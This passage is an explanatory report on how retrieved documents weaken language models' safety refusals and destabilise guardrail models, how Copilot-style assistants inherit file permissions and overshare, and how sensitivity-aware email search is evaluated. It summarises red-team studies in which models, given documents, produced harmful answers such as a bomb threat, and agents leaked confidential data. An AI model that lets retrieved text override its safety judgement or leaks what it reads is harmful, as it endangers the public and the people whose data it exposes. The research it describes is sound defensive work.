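An and colleagues suspect that the cause is a mismatch with safety training, though they did not test this directly. Developers mostly train models to refuse harmful questions that arrive without accompanying documents. A request to summarise sources looks different, and relevant passages may make the subject seem acceptable. Once the model starts to answer, they suggest, it tries to help by drawing on whatever it knows.

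Some of their other results fit, though. A single passage was enough to change the models' behaviour, and more passages made it worse. Llama-3-8B could also follow the instruction to ignore its memory when the question was harmless. Given five irrelevant passages, it answered only 0.3% of ordinary factual questions correctly, presumably because it looked for the answers in the passages.

### Four sets of documents

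In the Bloomberg test, the retriever determined which passages each model saw, so the researchers could not separate the effect of a harmful document from that of a harmless one on the same subject. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, dispensed with the retriever and chose the documents themselves. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write harmful questions that particular Wikipedia articles could answer, and put 346 of these to five open models under four conditions:

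- *No documents.* The model answers from memory.
- *A document with the answer.* The model gets the article behind the question.
- *On-topic documents.* The model gets related articles that don't contain the answer. For a question about a roadside bomb, these included an article on blast walls.
- *Random documents.* The model gets articles on harmless, unrelated subjects, such as arboretums.

The next table shows how often each model supplied the specific harmful information that the question asked for:

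| Model | No documents | Document with the answer | On-topic documents | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

These figures measure accuracy, and an accurate answer isn't always harmful. Three judge models separately classified the answers, and an answer counted as unsafe if at least two flagged it. The unsafe rates were lower than the accuracy rates, partly because the judges didn't flag some answers that described historical events or claimed an educational purpose.

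On this measure too, every model gave unsafe answers most often when the documents contained the answer, and random documents gave the safest results. With on-topic documents, Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave unsafe answers about as often as they did without documents, or less often. Phi's rate rose slightly from a very low level, and only Qwen became clearly more dangerous.

In one case, Qwen refused outright to explain how to disperse a chemical agent when given no documents. When given on-topic articles, it responded that they lacked the information but then listed steps. When given random articles, it also responded that they lacked the information but listed no steps.

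### Two kinds of refusal and three disagreeing judges

The good results with random documents are partly misleading. When Phi-4 was asked about a book's method for causing fatal car accidents and given no documents, it refused because the subject was dangerous. When it was given random documents, it said only that they were about gardening and that they didn't mention the book. Indira Saravanan and Fraser count these as different kinds of refusal, the first from unwillingness and the second from lack of information.

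The reason a model refuses matters, as it does at the reference desk. A model that refuses only because the answer is missing from its collection may give the answer as soon as someone adds a document containing it.

Some apparent refusals were in fact answers. Two people checked 100 refusals that another model had sorted by type, and each agreed with it about 85% of the time. Most disagreements were over answers in which the tested model apologised for having no documents and then answered from general knowledge.

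The judges of harm disagreed more. A common measure of agreement between two judges is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of answers on which they agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.66 for LlamaGuard and WildGuard, and 0.47 and 0.48 for the two pairs that included ShieldGemma.

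Even a kappa of 0.66 leaves a lot of disagreement about which answers are unsafe. LlamaGuard flagged 14.1% of all answers and WildGuard flagged 19.6%. At those rates, that kappa means the two agreed on about 90% of answers, but mostly because both passed the same harmless ones. They agreed on only about 56% of the answers that at least one of them flagged.

The choice of judge also changes which subjects look dangerous. ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% of answers about fraud and scams, while WildGuard flagged 16.2%. For explosives, ShieldGemma flagged a larger share than any other judge, at 33.8%. The pattern across the four conditions was similar whichever judge the researchers used, which makes it more trustworthy than any single percentage. The Bloomberg figures depend on one judge, which agreed with a second in 85% of cases.

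### Whether harmless documents are dangerous

In both studies, a model that was safe without documents wasn't necessarily safe with them. The models that were safest without documents were mostly still the safest with them, although Qwen went from third safest of the five to least safe. Models in both studies also added harmful material that wasn't in the documents.

The Bloomberg test and RAG-Safety-Bench differ on how often harmless documents lead to unsafe answers. In the Bloomberg test, nearly every model became less safe when given safe passages, while in RAG-Safety-Bench only Qwen clearly did so with on-topic articles. The questions may explain part of the difference. The Bloomberg set included requests for legal or financial advice and requests to write something, such as a misleading speech, which a model can produce without looking anything up. RAG-Safety-Bench left such requests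 out and asked for specific information, which a model may not have without the right article.

In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) collected 1,405 real web pages on the subjects of 320 harmful requests and sorted them by attitude, from warning against the activity to enabling it. They gave the pages to eight open models, and GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The average score was 1.80 without a page, 1.72 with pages on unrelated subjects, 2.25 with pages that warned against the activity and 2.91 with the most enabling pages.

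For example, Qwen2.5-14B refused to write a bomb threat, but after reading a page for fire wardens on evacuating a building and reporting incidents, it wrote a detailed threat that was not on the page. When the researchers masked the subject-specific words but left the warnings, models refused again. This suggests that the subject of a page brings out information a model already has, regardless of how the page presents that subject.

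The effect varies greatly between models, however. Warning pages raised the scores of the four Qwen2.5 models by about 0.7 on average, but those of the other four models by only about 0.2. Three of the eight models also appear in RAG-Safety-Bench, and they behaved much the same in both studies. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 1.97 to 2.90 and Llama-3.1-8B's from 1.76 to 1.93, while Gemma-3-12B's fell from 2.02 to 1.97. Llama's result is hard to interpret because nearly half its outputs with pages were only a request to fetch the page. An operator therefore can't assume that harmless documents are either safe or dangerous with every model.

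The average score was also higher when a model received the harmful request and fetched a page in the same turn (2.66) than when it fetched the page one turn before the request (2.44). Nawal and colleagues suggest that a model is less likely to refuse a request it has begun to act on. An assistant that searches the web for each question normally receives the request and fetches pages in the same turn.

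### Assistants that decide when to search

In the tests described so far, the researchers or their software chose the documents. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, tested agents, which decide for themselves whether to search. Qwen2.5-3B refused 96% of one set of harmful prompts without search, 68% with Wikipedia and 55% with the open web. GPT-4o-mini refused 96%, 85% and 89% under the same conditions. On 250 harmless prompts, search did not significantly change the safety of another model's answers.

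Reminding the agents to consider ethics before searching and again before answering helped only partly. It raised Qwen's refusal rate with web search from 55% to 77%, but GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate with Wikipedia fell from 85% to 76%.

Yu and colleagues also found that the first document caused most of the decline in safety, and that adding more documents or making the search more accurate changed little. They conclude that the decline is largely independent of the retrieved content. That goes further than their evidence, because they varied only how much the agents found and how accurately. Both later studies also found that unrelated documents have no such effect.

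Most of these models are small, and newer ones have replaced nearly all of them. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because their questions would have broken the providers' terms. Nawal and colleagues' results for larger commercial models are somewhat encouraging. Warning pages raised the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet by only 0.07 to 0.09, but they raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 0.61.

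Three studies from autumn 2026 tested related weaknesses in newer models:

- *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) used harmful requests that combined text and images. Claude Opus 4.6 failed to refuse 13.6% of them without tools and 18.1% with tools. The average for commercial models rose from 22.1% to 26.3%.
- *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compared GPT-6-Luna with DrugAgent, a scientific agent that runs on it. Explicit refusals of harmful requests fell from 46.0% to 8.7%, but harmful answers fell as well, from 2.7% to 1.3%.
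- *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) gave four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, unreliable search results for factual questions. The models abandoned 33% to 40% of the answers they had got right without searching.

The second result is a reason to read Yu's refusal rates cautiously, since an agent that refuses less doesn't necessarily do more harm. The third is about facts rather than dangerous requests, but it shows that retrieved text still strongly influences much more capable models.

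These tests are useful for comparing models and safeguards, but their percentages don't measure how often real users will see a harmful answer. Researchers wrote or selected the questions to be harmful, whereas most visitors to an archive ask ordinary questions, such as when a bridge opened.

### Where to put the safeguard

An operator can screen the documents, the question or the finished answer, or choose a model whose safety training included search. Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, compared several of these on a Qwen2.5-7B agent that they had first trained only to find correct answers. Nawal and colleagues tried other filters on their own models. The studies used different questions and scoring, so only results from the same study are directly comparable:

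| Safeguard | Tested by | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove unsafe documents | Zhan and colleagues | Harmful answers fell from 32.4% to 31.7% | The model can still answer from memory |
| Block unsafe searches | Zhan and colleagues | Harmful answers fell from 32.4% to 30.5% | The model can answer without searching |
| Screen the question and page together | Nawal and colleagues | The filter caught 86.1% of harmful pairs | It caught only 35.0% when the request was for a neutral summary |
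| Screen the finished answer | Nawal and colleagues | Harmful answers fell to 5.1%, from 47.1% in the main test | The false-positive rate was 21–25% |
| Train the model for safe search | Zhan and colleagues | Harmful answers fell from 32.4% to 2.2% | The operator must be able to retrain the model |

Document filters did badly partly because they missed many harmful pages. Llama Guard 3 flagged only 39.4% of the pages that directly enabled a harmful activity. Yet removing the right document can help a great deal. In RAG-Safety-Bench, Ministral gave the harmful information 90.7% of the time when it was given the crucial article and 18.8% of the time when it was given related ones instead. Document control is therefore better suited to an archive whose staff already know the engineer's drawing is dangerous than to a web assistant that relies on software to judge every page.

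Filtering answers works wherever the harmful material came from, including the model's memory. But it also blocks harmless answers, and a false-positive rate above 20% is far too high for a public service. Screening the question and page together looked much better, blocking none of 488 harmless pairs. However, a test of that size can't rule out a true false-positive rate of about 0.6%, which would mean around 60,000 wrongly blocked questions out of ten million.

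Harmless documents can also cause errors in the guardrail models that screen questions and answers. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five of these models on 6,795 harmful questions, with and without harmless Wikipedia passages. Adding the passages changed 10.9% of verdicts on the questions on average, and 24% for Llama Guard 4. On average, 72% of the changes were from right to wrong. When the guardrails judged finished answers, 8.4% of verdicts changed. One passage was enough to cause most of the effect.

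When the question was harmless, the passages more often corrected a guardrail's mistake, so they seem to push guardrails towards a verdict of "safe" whatever the question. Harmful passages can instead push a model towards the wrongful refusals that Maskey and colleagues measured.

She and her colleagues tried two remedies. Having the largest guardrail reason for longer reduced the share of verdicts that changed by only 0.5 percentage points for questions and 1.5 for answers. Telling the guardrails to ignore the documents reduced the changes in several cases, but for four of the five guardrails, a larger share of the remaining changes to verdicts on questions were for the worse. A simpler precaution is to have the guardrail check the question before the software adds any passages. It can then check the question and passages together.

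Safety training produced by far the largest improvement in Zhan and colleagues' study. They mixed about 79,000 ordinary questions with 12,000 harmful prompts, and rewarded the model for answering the questions correctly and for replying to the harmful prompts safely and helpfully. They also rewarded safe search queries and penalised unsafe ones. Without these query rewards and penalties, the harmful rate was 8.9% instead of 2.2%. The trained model did as well as before on general-knowledge questions.

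These results probably overstate how well the method works. The same judge model rewarded the agent in training and graded it afterwards, so the agent may have learned what that judge scores highly. General-knowledge questions also don't show whether the agent now refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous. A smaller, 3B version improved less, from 51.4% to 14.3% on the same prompts. Filtering the original training data would limit what a model can add from memory, but not what it can take from a document.

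An archive that rents a model can't retrain it, but it can ask the vendor whether the model's safety tests included retrieved documents. Tests without documents can make a model seem safer or less safe than it is when it uses them. An and colleagues found, for example, that most attack prompts that got past Llama-3-8B's safeguards without documents failed once the researchers added documents.

The archive can also run a small version of RAG-Safety-Bench on its own collection. Staff could ask a dangerous question about the Mill Street bridge with the index switched off, then with it on. If the model gives the harmful answer both times, restricting documents won't help, and the archive needs an answer filter or a different model. If the model gives it only with the index on, staff can check the passages the retriever returned and should restrict any that contain the answer. If none do, the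 model has supplied the answer from memory or pieced it together, and the archive has to control the answer instead.

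## Office assistants that inherit file permissions

The town archive's staff choose which records their assistant can search. A company that installs an office assistant usually lets it search almost everything employees have saved, and relies on the files' existing permissions to control who sees what. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions from a company's documents, emails and chats, works this way. Redmond (2026) reports in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026* that more than 30 million people had paid licences by July 2026.

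### How permission trimming works

Companies that use Microsoft 365 keep most of their shared documents in SharePoint, where each file has a list of the people and groups who may open it. According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot searches one index of the whole company's SharePoint files but shows each employee only results from files they can already open.

The documentation for Azure AI Search, a service that developers use to build their own assistants, describes the check in more detail. According to Microsoft, it has four steps:

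1. The assistant sends the search service the question and a token that identifies the employee.
2. The service looks up the groups the employee belongs to, such as "Finance" or "All staff".
3. It turns the employee's identity and groups into a filter, and compares this with a copy of each document's access list in the index.
4. It returns only the documents that match.

In symbols, user u can open file f if

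A(f) ∩ ({u} ∪ G(u)) ≠ ∅

Here A(f) is the set of people and groups on the file's access list, and G(u) is the set of groups that u belongs to. The user can open the file if the list contains u or any one of those groups. In Mukurtu, the Indigenous archive software, a user must instead satisfy every protocol on an item, so adding a protocol can only shrink the audience. Adding an entry to an access list can only enlarge it, so one careless "All staff" entry opens the file to all staff, however carefully the other entries were chosen.

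The timing of the filter matters too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes filtering after retrieval as the easiest method to build and the weakest. By then the search has returned forbidden passages, and only the filter keeps them from the model. Late filtering can also make answers worse. If the retriever picks five passages and the filter drops four, the model has one left, whereas a retriever that searches only permitted files can still find five. The same work recommends a separate index for the most sensitive files.

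A fixed rule is also safer than asking a language model to judge who may see what. *ARBITER* (2025) tested a system that made this judgement from descriptions of employees' roles, and it was right 85% of the time. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of such defences, notes that a simple fixed filter did better. It also cites a test in which permission checks inside the database cut leaks between customers from two in 1,000 queries to none. That difference is small, so the better argument for the fixed check is that it gives the same result every time.

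Fixed checks still fail when their information is wrong. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) warns that if the index holds copies of the access lists, an employee who loses access to a file may still get answers from it until the next update. Early test versions of Azure AI Search had a worse weakness, since they could return every document if a developer forgot to send the employee's token. Since November 2025, the service has withheld protected documents in that case.

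### Labels, and a fault that ignored them

An access list determines whether someone can open a file. Companies can also add a sensitivity label, such as "Confidential", to control what people and software may do with the file afterwards. Microsoft says Copilot can link to an encrypted document but won't summarise it if the employee has permission to view the text but not copy it. Some archives similarly let readers study fragile or restricted papers but not photograph them.

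A company can also use a data loss prevention policy to stop Copilot from processing anything with a particular label. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test of such a policy with a confidential email about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content because of the label. This is similar to the International Council on Archives' guidance that archivists should say closed material exists when they can do so safely. Revealing that the email existed was safe in this test because the person asking had written it.

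In early 2026 the policy failed for two email folders, Sent Items and Drafts. Customers first reported on 21 January that Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled confidential. In a notice on 3 February, Microsoft blamed a "code issue". By 10 February it was rolling out a fix, which it expected to finish by the 24th. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros said Sent Items should have been an easy place to test the policy, and asked whether the error had been there from the start.

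Microsoft told ITPro that the Copilot bug "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see" (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). The users had written the confidential emails themselves. Microsoft did not disclose how many customers were affected, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*.

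Microsoft's account offers reassurance that the text did not reach people without permission to read it, but not that the policy worked. Companies use these policies to keep some text away from AI, even when the person asking may read it. Minasyan (2025) notes in *Mitigate Oversharing to Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agents*, a Microsoft blog post, that some regulations require this for personal information. Microsoft also said that its data protection policies "remained intact", which is hard to reconcile with software that did not follow one of them.

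Labels have gaps even when the software works as designed. A label on a SharePoint site doesn't pass to the files in it, and Copilot doesn't recognise labels on Teams chats and meetings.

Summaries can lose protection too. According to Microsoft, a new document that Copilot writes from labelled sources gets the label with the highest priority. If one source is restricted to the legal department and another to personnel, the new document takes the restrictions of only one of them. Mukurtu's approach of requiring readers to meet every protocol would be stricter.

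In a later incident, in October 2026, researchers found thousands of shared conversations with Meta's Muse assistant in public internet records. Some contained data on employees' absences, and Meta stopped the sharing feature, according to Human Resources Director's *Meta Muse AI stops sharing feature as corporate leaks exposed* (2026). A correct access list on the original file would not have helped, because it doesn't apply to information in a shared chat.

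### A salary file that everyone could open

An office assistant can also expose a sensitive file even when permission trimming works correctly. Suppose that in 2019 Anna Reid, a personnel manager at a 400-employee company, needed three department heads to check a PDF of everyone's salary. She saved it on a SharePoint site and, in a hurry, shared it with "Everyone except external users", a built-in group that covers the whole company. The department heads checked the figures, and everyone forgot about the file.

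In 2026 the company installs an assistant. Tom Ellis, who works in sales, asks it, "What do people in my job usually earn here?" The software identifies Tom and finds that he belongs to the group on the PDF's access list, as every employee does. The retriever ranks the page of sales salaries first because it is closest in meaning to his question. The assistant replies that his five colleagues earned between £38,000 and £52,000 in 2019 and cites the PDF.

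Nobody has broken a rule, and the filter has worked correctly. Tom could have opened the file at any time in the previous seven years, but he didn't know it existed. Practical obscurity had protected the salaries, as it had the people on the Nazi Party cards.

Reid could have avoided this by sending a link instead. A Microsoft employee explained on an event page by Gilbert (2025) that Copilot returns files shared with the whole-company group, but returns a file shared by link only after the person asking has clicked the link. The two choices probably looked much the same to Reid.

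By 2024, Microsoft was warning customers about files that too many people can open. Employees save documents without checking who can open the folder, or share with a large group because it is easier than listing names. Microsoft acknowledged that Copilot may then use "broadly shared files that the user is unaware of". Minasyan adds that some sites are open to the whole company by default, and that a file's permissions may not match those of the site it is on.

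An archive normally keeps a restricted record closed until a set date or until someone decides to open it. Reid's file looks worse by comparison, because she opened it to 400 people without meaning to, recorded no reason, and set no date for closing it again. An overshared file like this stays open until somebody notices, and her colleagues couldn't object because they didn't know their salaries were visible.

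Once someone notices, the company can remove the group from the access list, which solves the problem for that file. It can also use a setting called Restricted Content Discovery to hide the whole site from Copilot while it checks the other files. Hiding the site is quicker but leaves the permissions unchanged, so Tom could still open the PDF if he knew where it was. The personnel staff who need the site would also find it harder to search. In the longer term, Microsoft recommends "just enough access", where employees can open only what their jobs require, with regular reviews to find files that too many people can see.

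### How common oversharing is

Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity told Fortune that his firm had seen "many cases" in which AI agents revealed important information to employees who shouldn't have had it, but he gave no figure (John, 2026). The article, *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, takes its title from a sketch about an employee who learns from Copilot that her job is ending. Bargury argues that companies built their permission systems assuming that a tedious search would deter nosy people, but agents "don't get frustrated or tired".

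Several companies have published survey figures:

| Company behind the survey | Finding | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| CoreView, July 2026 | Two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot over fears for confidential data | Palmer |
| ShareGate, September 2026 | 77% had problems governing Microsoft 365 | Muncaster |
| BlackFog, November 2026 | 47% of 400 security decision-makers had seen AI tools expose sensitive data | Mitchell |

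The full reports are in Palmer (2026), *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns*, Muncaster (2026), *Over 75% of Organizations Experience Microsoft 365 Governance Issues*, and Mitchell (2026), *BlackFog warns approved AI tools expose sensitive data*. All three companies sell software for managing or protecting data, so they benefit from alarming results. The surveys also record what managers feared or remembered, and none of the figures is a count of the files that too many people can open.

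BlackFog found that 77% of organisations with an incident said it involved an AI tool they had approved. Banning unapproved chatbots would therefore not have solved the problem for most of them.

A company can measure oversharing by sampling sensitive files and comparing how many people can open each one with how many need it. For Reid's PDF, those numbers are 400 and perhaps four. Microsoft's tools can help, but the default check that Minasyan describes covers only the 100 most active SharePoint sites each week. A forgotten salary file is more likely to be on a less active site, so the company should check those sites separately.

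### What a reading room checks

When someone asks to see a restricted file in an archive, an archivist usually checks their identity, may ask what the research is for, and explains any conditions, such as a ban on copying names. Staff then bring one box or folder at a time, watch the reader use it, and record who saw what. An access list covers only the first of these checks, whether this person may open this file.

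File permissions don't account for purpose. A personnel officer needs to be able to open any employee's file for work, but not to find out what a neighbour earns, and the software can't distinguish between these uses.

File permissions also don't account for quantity. The officer might open all 400 files over a year, a few at a time, but an assistant can go through hundreds of them to answer one question, such as who has taken the most sick leave. Each access is permitted, but the company may never have wanted anyone to make the resulting list.

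Combining files can reveal something that is in none of them. Suppose that Tom moves to a two-person team and may see its staff list and its annual pay budget of £104,000. He earns £45,000, so his colleague earns

£104,000 − £45,000 = £59,000

Tom could work this out himself, but he would have to think of it and find the budget. If he asks the assistant whether his pay is fair, it might find the budget and work this out without being told to. Correcting the permissions on Reid's PDF would not prevent this.

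An access list also doesn't control what happens to the answer. Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026) reports a test by the data security company Cyberhaven in which agents that could publish outside a company disclosed confidential information in 87 of 100 simulated tasks. The test illustrates how an agent with permission to read confidential information and publish other material can end up publishing what it has read. However, Cyberhaven sells protection against such leaks, and simulated tasks don't show how often they happen in real offices.

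The audience may be inside the company. If a personnel officer asks about salaries in a group chat, everyone in the chat can read the reply. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, argue that an assistant should use only documents that everyone in the conversation may open:

D(chat) = D(u₁) ∩ D(u₂) ∩ … ∩ D(uₙ)

Here D(u) is the set of documents that user u may open. Microsoft, where the researchers work, uses a weaker rule in Channel Agent, its assistant for group channels in Teams. Channel Agent checks the permissions of the person who asks and warns that others in the channel may not be entitled to the answer.

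Under the strict rule, one newcomer with few permissions could make the assistant nearly useless to a channel of 50 people. A better compromise for sensitive questions would be to send the answer privately to the person who asked. Bhatt and colleagues also show that hostile text hidden in an email can cause leaks when an assistant helps someone reply to it.

### Adding purpose to permissions

*AGL-1* (2026) proposes that an assistant also consider the business purpose of each request, and log a reason whenever it allows, refuses or redacts something. The purpose is hard to establish, because an employee who wants to snoop can type a false reason such as "payroll check".

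*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a more reliable method, using the example of an insurance officer who may see claim 4471 because it is in her work queue, but may not see claim 4472. The software doesn't have to rely on anything she types, since the queue shows what she is working on. This method suits jobs made up of separate cases, such as insurance, social work or technical support. It would be much harder to apply to a manager whose work covers the whole company.

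Many hospitals use a looser check called "breaking the glass". A doctor can open a restricted record in an emergency by giving a reason, and the hospital may review the access afterwards. Staff can still lie, but they know someone may compare the reason with the patient's treatment. An office assistant could also ask for a reason, subject to later review, before opening disciplinary files, where a delay of a few seconds would hardly matter.

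A company can't assign an archivist to every employee, and most questions don't need one. Access lists are fast, treat everyone with the same permissions alike, and spare employees from explaining why they want the holiday policy. The reading room's methods make sense for a few kinds of record, such as salaries, medical notes and complaints. The company could leave these out of the general index and let a small group search them through a separate assistant that limits how many people's files it uses in one answer.

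Microsoft's audit records include which files Copilot used and what labels they had, so a company could investigate an account whose questions suddenly draw on 50 personnel files in an afternoon. The company should tell employees that it reviews these records and let only a few people see them.

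## Searching a mixed collection without showing its sensitive part

A company can put its salary files in a separate index because it knows which files they are. Email is harder to separate because people write about a contract, a colleague's illness and a quarrel with the boss on the same day, sometimes in the same message. An archive that receives a career's worth of email has to find the sensitive parts before it can restrict them.

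### Two politicians' emails

Sayed (2021), in *Search Among Sensitive Content*, compares two American politicians who released emails around the time they ran for president. One of them, Hillary Clinton, asked the State Department to review hers first. The review took about 50 people, 30 of them part-time, nearly a year. McDonald and Oard (2021), in a tutorial with the same title, report that the department released 26,118 emails, more than 2,000 of them with redactions, and withheld 1,223 entirely. At that pace, reviewing a million emails would take about 30 years.

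Jeb Bush put about 280,000 messages from his time as governor of Florida online all at once. They came down two days later, after outsiders found sensitive content in them.

The people who write emails could label the sensitive ones, but they have little reason to do it carefully. Sayed mentions lawyers who add a confidentiality notice to every message, which protects the lawyers but doesn't help a later archivist identify the sensitive messages. Donors also worry about things that software can't recognise by their form, and McDonald and Oard list gossip, swearing and old professional feuds.

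Sensitivity-aware search is meant to open a mixed collection to users without someone having to read all of it first. The software indexes everything, so the search has to keep sensitive messages out of the results.

### A test collection from Enron's emails

To test such a system, researchers need realistic searches and a collection in which they know which messages are relevant and which are sensitive. Few people will share their sensitive messages for this, but a federal regulator published the emails of employees at the energy company Enron while investigating its collapse. McKechnie, McDonald and Macdonald (2026) turned 129,821 of these emails into a test collection called SARA, described in *A Sensitivity-Aware Test Collection for Search Among Personal Information*.

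They used software that finds words that tend to occur together to pick out 50 topics. After checking that each topic had both relevant and sensitive emails, they wrote a short description for each one of what a searcher might want. One description, for example, was of a searcher who wanted to know how Enron's employees booked flights and where they went. Paid online workers turned the descriptions into 150 search queries, three for each topic.

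Other workers judged which emails were relevant, using 1,702 emails that people had already sorted by content for an earlier project. Judging every email against every topic would have meant 85,100 decisions, so the workers saw only those that at least one of 18 search set-ups had ranked in its top 20. Three people judged each pairing of topic and email, and the majority decided, which produced 11,471 human judgements. A language model then judged emails from the rest of the collection, bringing the total to 800,157. When 56 search systems were ranked using the human judgements and then the machine's, the order was much the same (a rank correlation of 0.82), so the machine's judgements seem good enough for comparing systems.

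The sensitivity labels are much weaker. In the earlier project, people had marked some of the 1,702 emails as purely personal, and others as personal but in a professional context, such as a message recommending an acquaintance for a job. McKechnie and colleagues count both kinds as sensitive. They trained a model on the labelled emails and used it to label the other 128,000 or so. On human-labelled emails it had not trained on, the model found only 53% of the sensitive ones, and only 47% of the emails it flagged were sensitive. If it does no better on the rest of the collection, more than half of SARA's "sensitive" labels are wrong.

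Even a correct label can hide something important. One email in SARA asks an Enron executive to help win Vice President Cheney's support for stem cell funding, and mentions that a campaigner's son has diabetes. McKechnie and colleagues class it as purely personal, but a historian of corporate lobbying would want to read it. An archivist could release most of the email by redacting the details about the family, while software that labels whole emails can only show or hide all of it.

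Sensitivity also depends on who decides. *Comparing Intrinsic and Extrinsic Evaluation of Sensitivity Classification*, by Sayed, Mallekav and Oard, describes an older test collection of emails from a defunct technology company known as Avocado. Annotators labelled the messages on behalf of two fictional donors. John Snibert wants an archive to document his career but fears he has overlooked something. Holly Palmer was reluctant to donate at all. The annotators marked 49% of the messages they read for Snibert as sensitive, but only 17% of those they read for Palmer. The gap isn't only a matter of temperament, because most of the search topics also differed. Still, a classifier trained on one donor's wishes could easily be wrong for the other.

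Some researchers objected to using Enron's emails because paid strangers would read them. McKechnie and colleagues reply that the emails have been public for over a decade and that former employees could ask to have theirs removed. This is a fair answer for employees who followed the case, but a weaker one for a friend or relative who wrote to an employee and doesn't know the emails are online.

### What a sensitive result should cost

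Search engineers usually score a ranking by its discounted cumulative gain (DCG), which adds up the value of the results and gives less credit to those further down. Cost-sensitive DCG also subtracts a penalty for each sensitive document shown:

CS-DCG@k = Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ [gᵢ / log₂(i + 1) − cᵢ]

Here k is the number of results shown, gᵢ is the value of the result in position i, log₂(i + 1) is the usual discount for that position, and cᵢ is the penalty, which is zero for a harmless document. The discount doesn't apply to the penalty, so a sensitive email is penalized as heavily in tenth place as in first.

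Two rankings of the town's emails about repairs to the Mill Street bridge can serve as an example. McDonald and Oard assign a value of 3 to a highly relevant document, 1 to a moderately relevant document and 0 to an irrelevant one.

| Position | Ranking A | Ranking B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highly relevant, harmless | Highly relevant, harmless |
| 2 | Highly relevant, sensitive | Moderately relevant, harmless |
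| 3 | Moderately relevant, harmless | Irrelevant, harmless |

If c is the penalty for the one sensitive email, the scores are

A = 3/1 + 3/1.585 + 1/2 − c ≈ 5.39 − c

B = 3/1 + 1/1.585 + 0/2 ≈ 3.63

McDonald and Oard use a penalty of 5, which gives ranking A a score of 0.39, far below ranking B's. With a penalty of 1, A scores 4.39, which is higher than B's score. The two rankings tie when the penalty is about 1.76.

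Someone has to choose the penalty, because neither the emails nor the formula determines which value is right. If the sensitive email explains that the repairs were late because the engineer had a breakdown, choosing a penalty of 1 means deciding that this explanation is worth the exposure. Whoever chooses the number makes that decision for every search, and the engineer probably has no say in it.

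Researchers have set different penalties for showing sensitive documents. Sayed and colleagues used a penalty of 12. McKechnie and colleagues recommend a penalty equal to the highest possible relevance score, so that one sensitive email cancels out an otherwise perfect page. Sayed also devised a stricter measure, which gives the same negative score to every page with at least one sensitive document. That suits a collection where any leak is unacceptable, but it doesn't reward a system for cutting three leaks to one. In another version, each further sensitive document adds a smaller penalty than the one before. Sayed concludes that no single measure can be "right".

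An archive could also vary the penalty by document, since a lunch date and a medical diagnosis are both personal, but exposing the diagnosis is worse. Staff would then have to judge how bad each kind of exposure is, which archivists already do informally when they decide what to close.

### How well the searches did

McKechnie and colleagues tested three search methods on SARA. BM25 matches keywords, while monoT5 and RankZephyr use language models to reorder the results that BM25 finds. The researchers ran each method alone and with a filter that removed emails a classifier had flagged. The better of their two filters used T5, a small language model they had trained for the task:

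| Search method | Relevance score | Sensitive emails in the top ten | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.525 | 0.75 | 0.905 |
| BM25 with T5 filter | 0.528 | 0.29 | 0.948 |
| monoT5 | 0.700 | 0.45 | 0.942 |
| monoT5 with T5 filter | 0.703 | 0.17 | 0.969 |
| RankZephyr | 0.743 | 0.81 | 0.910 |
| RankZephyr with T5 filter | 0.730 | 0.28 | 0.959 |

The third column shows an average per search. The last column shows cost-sensitive DCG, rescaled so that the worst possible ranking scores 0 and the best scores 1.

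RankZephyr was the best at finding relevant emails but also showed the largest number of sensitive ones, so an archive that chose its search software by relevance alone would have picked the one that exposed the most sensitive material. The T5 filter removed roughly two-thirds of the sensitive results and hardly changed relevance. The other filter, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that the researchers simply asked to spot sensitive emails, caught only 14% of them. A Qwen model nine times the size caught 33%. Both are older models, and newer ones may do better.

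The combined scores look more reassuring than they should. The worst possible page has ten sensitive emails, so with the recommended penalty, one sensitive email lowers the score by only about 0.09. Plain BM25 scored above 0.9 while showing, on average, three sensitive emails in every four searches. An archive should look at the third column first. Even the best system showed one sensitive email in every six searches, so a historian who ran 60 searches in a day would see about ten. But the researchers chose topics that had sensitive emails, so ordinary searches might turn up fewer.

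The T5 filter may also be worse than it looks. Another T5 model supplied nearly all the sensitivity labels, so the test partly measures how well two similar models agree.

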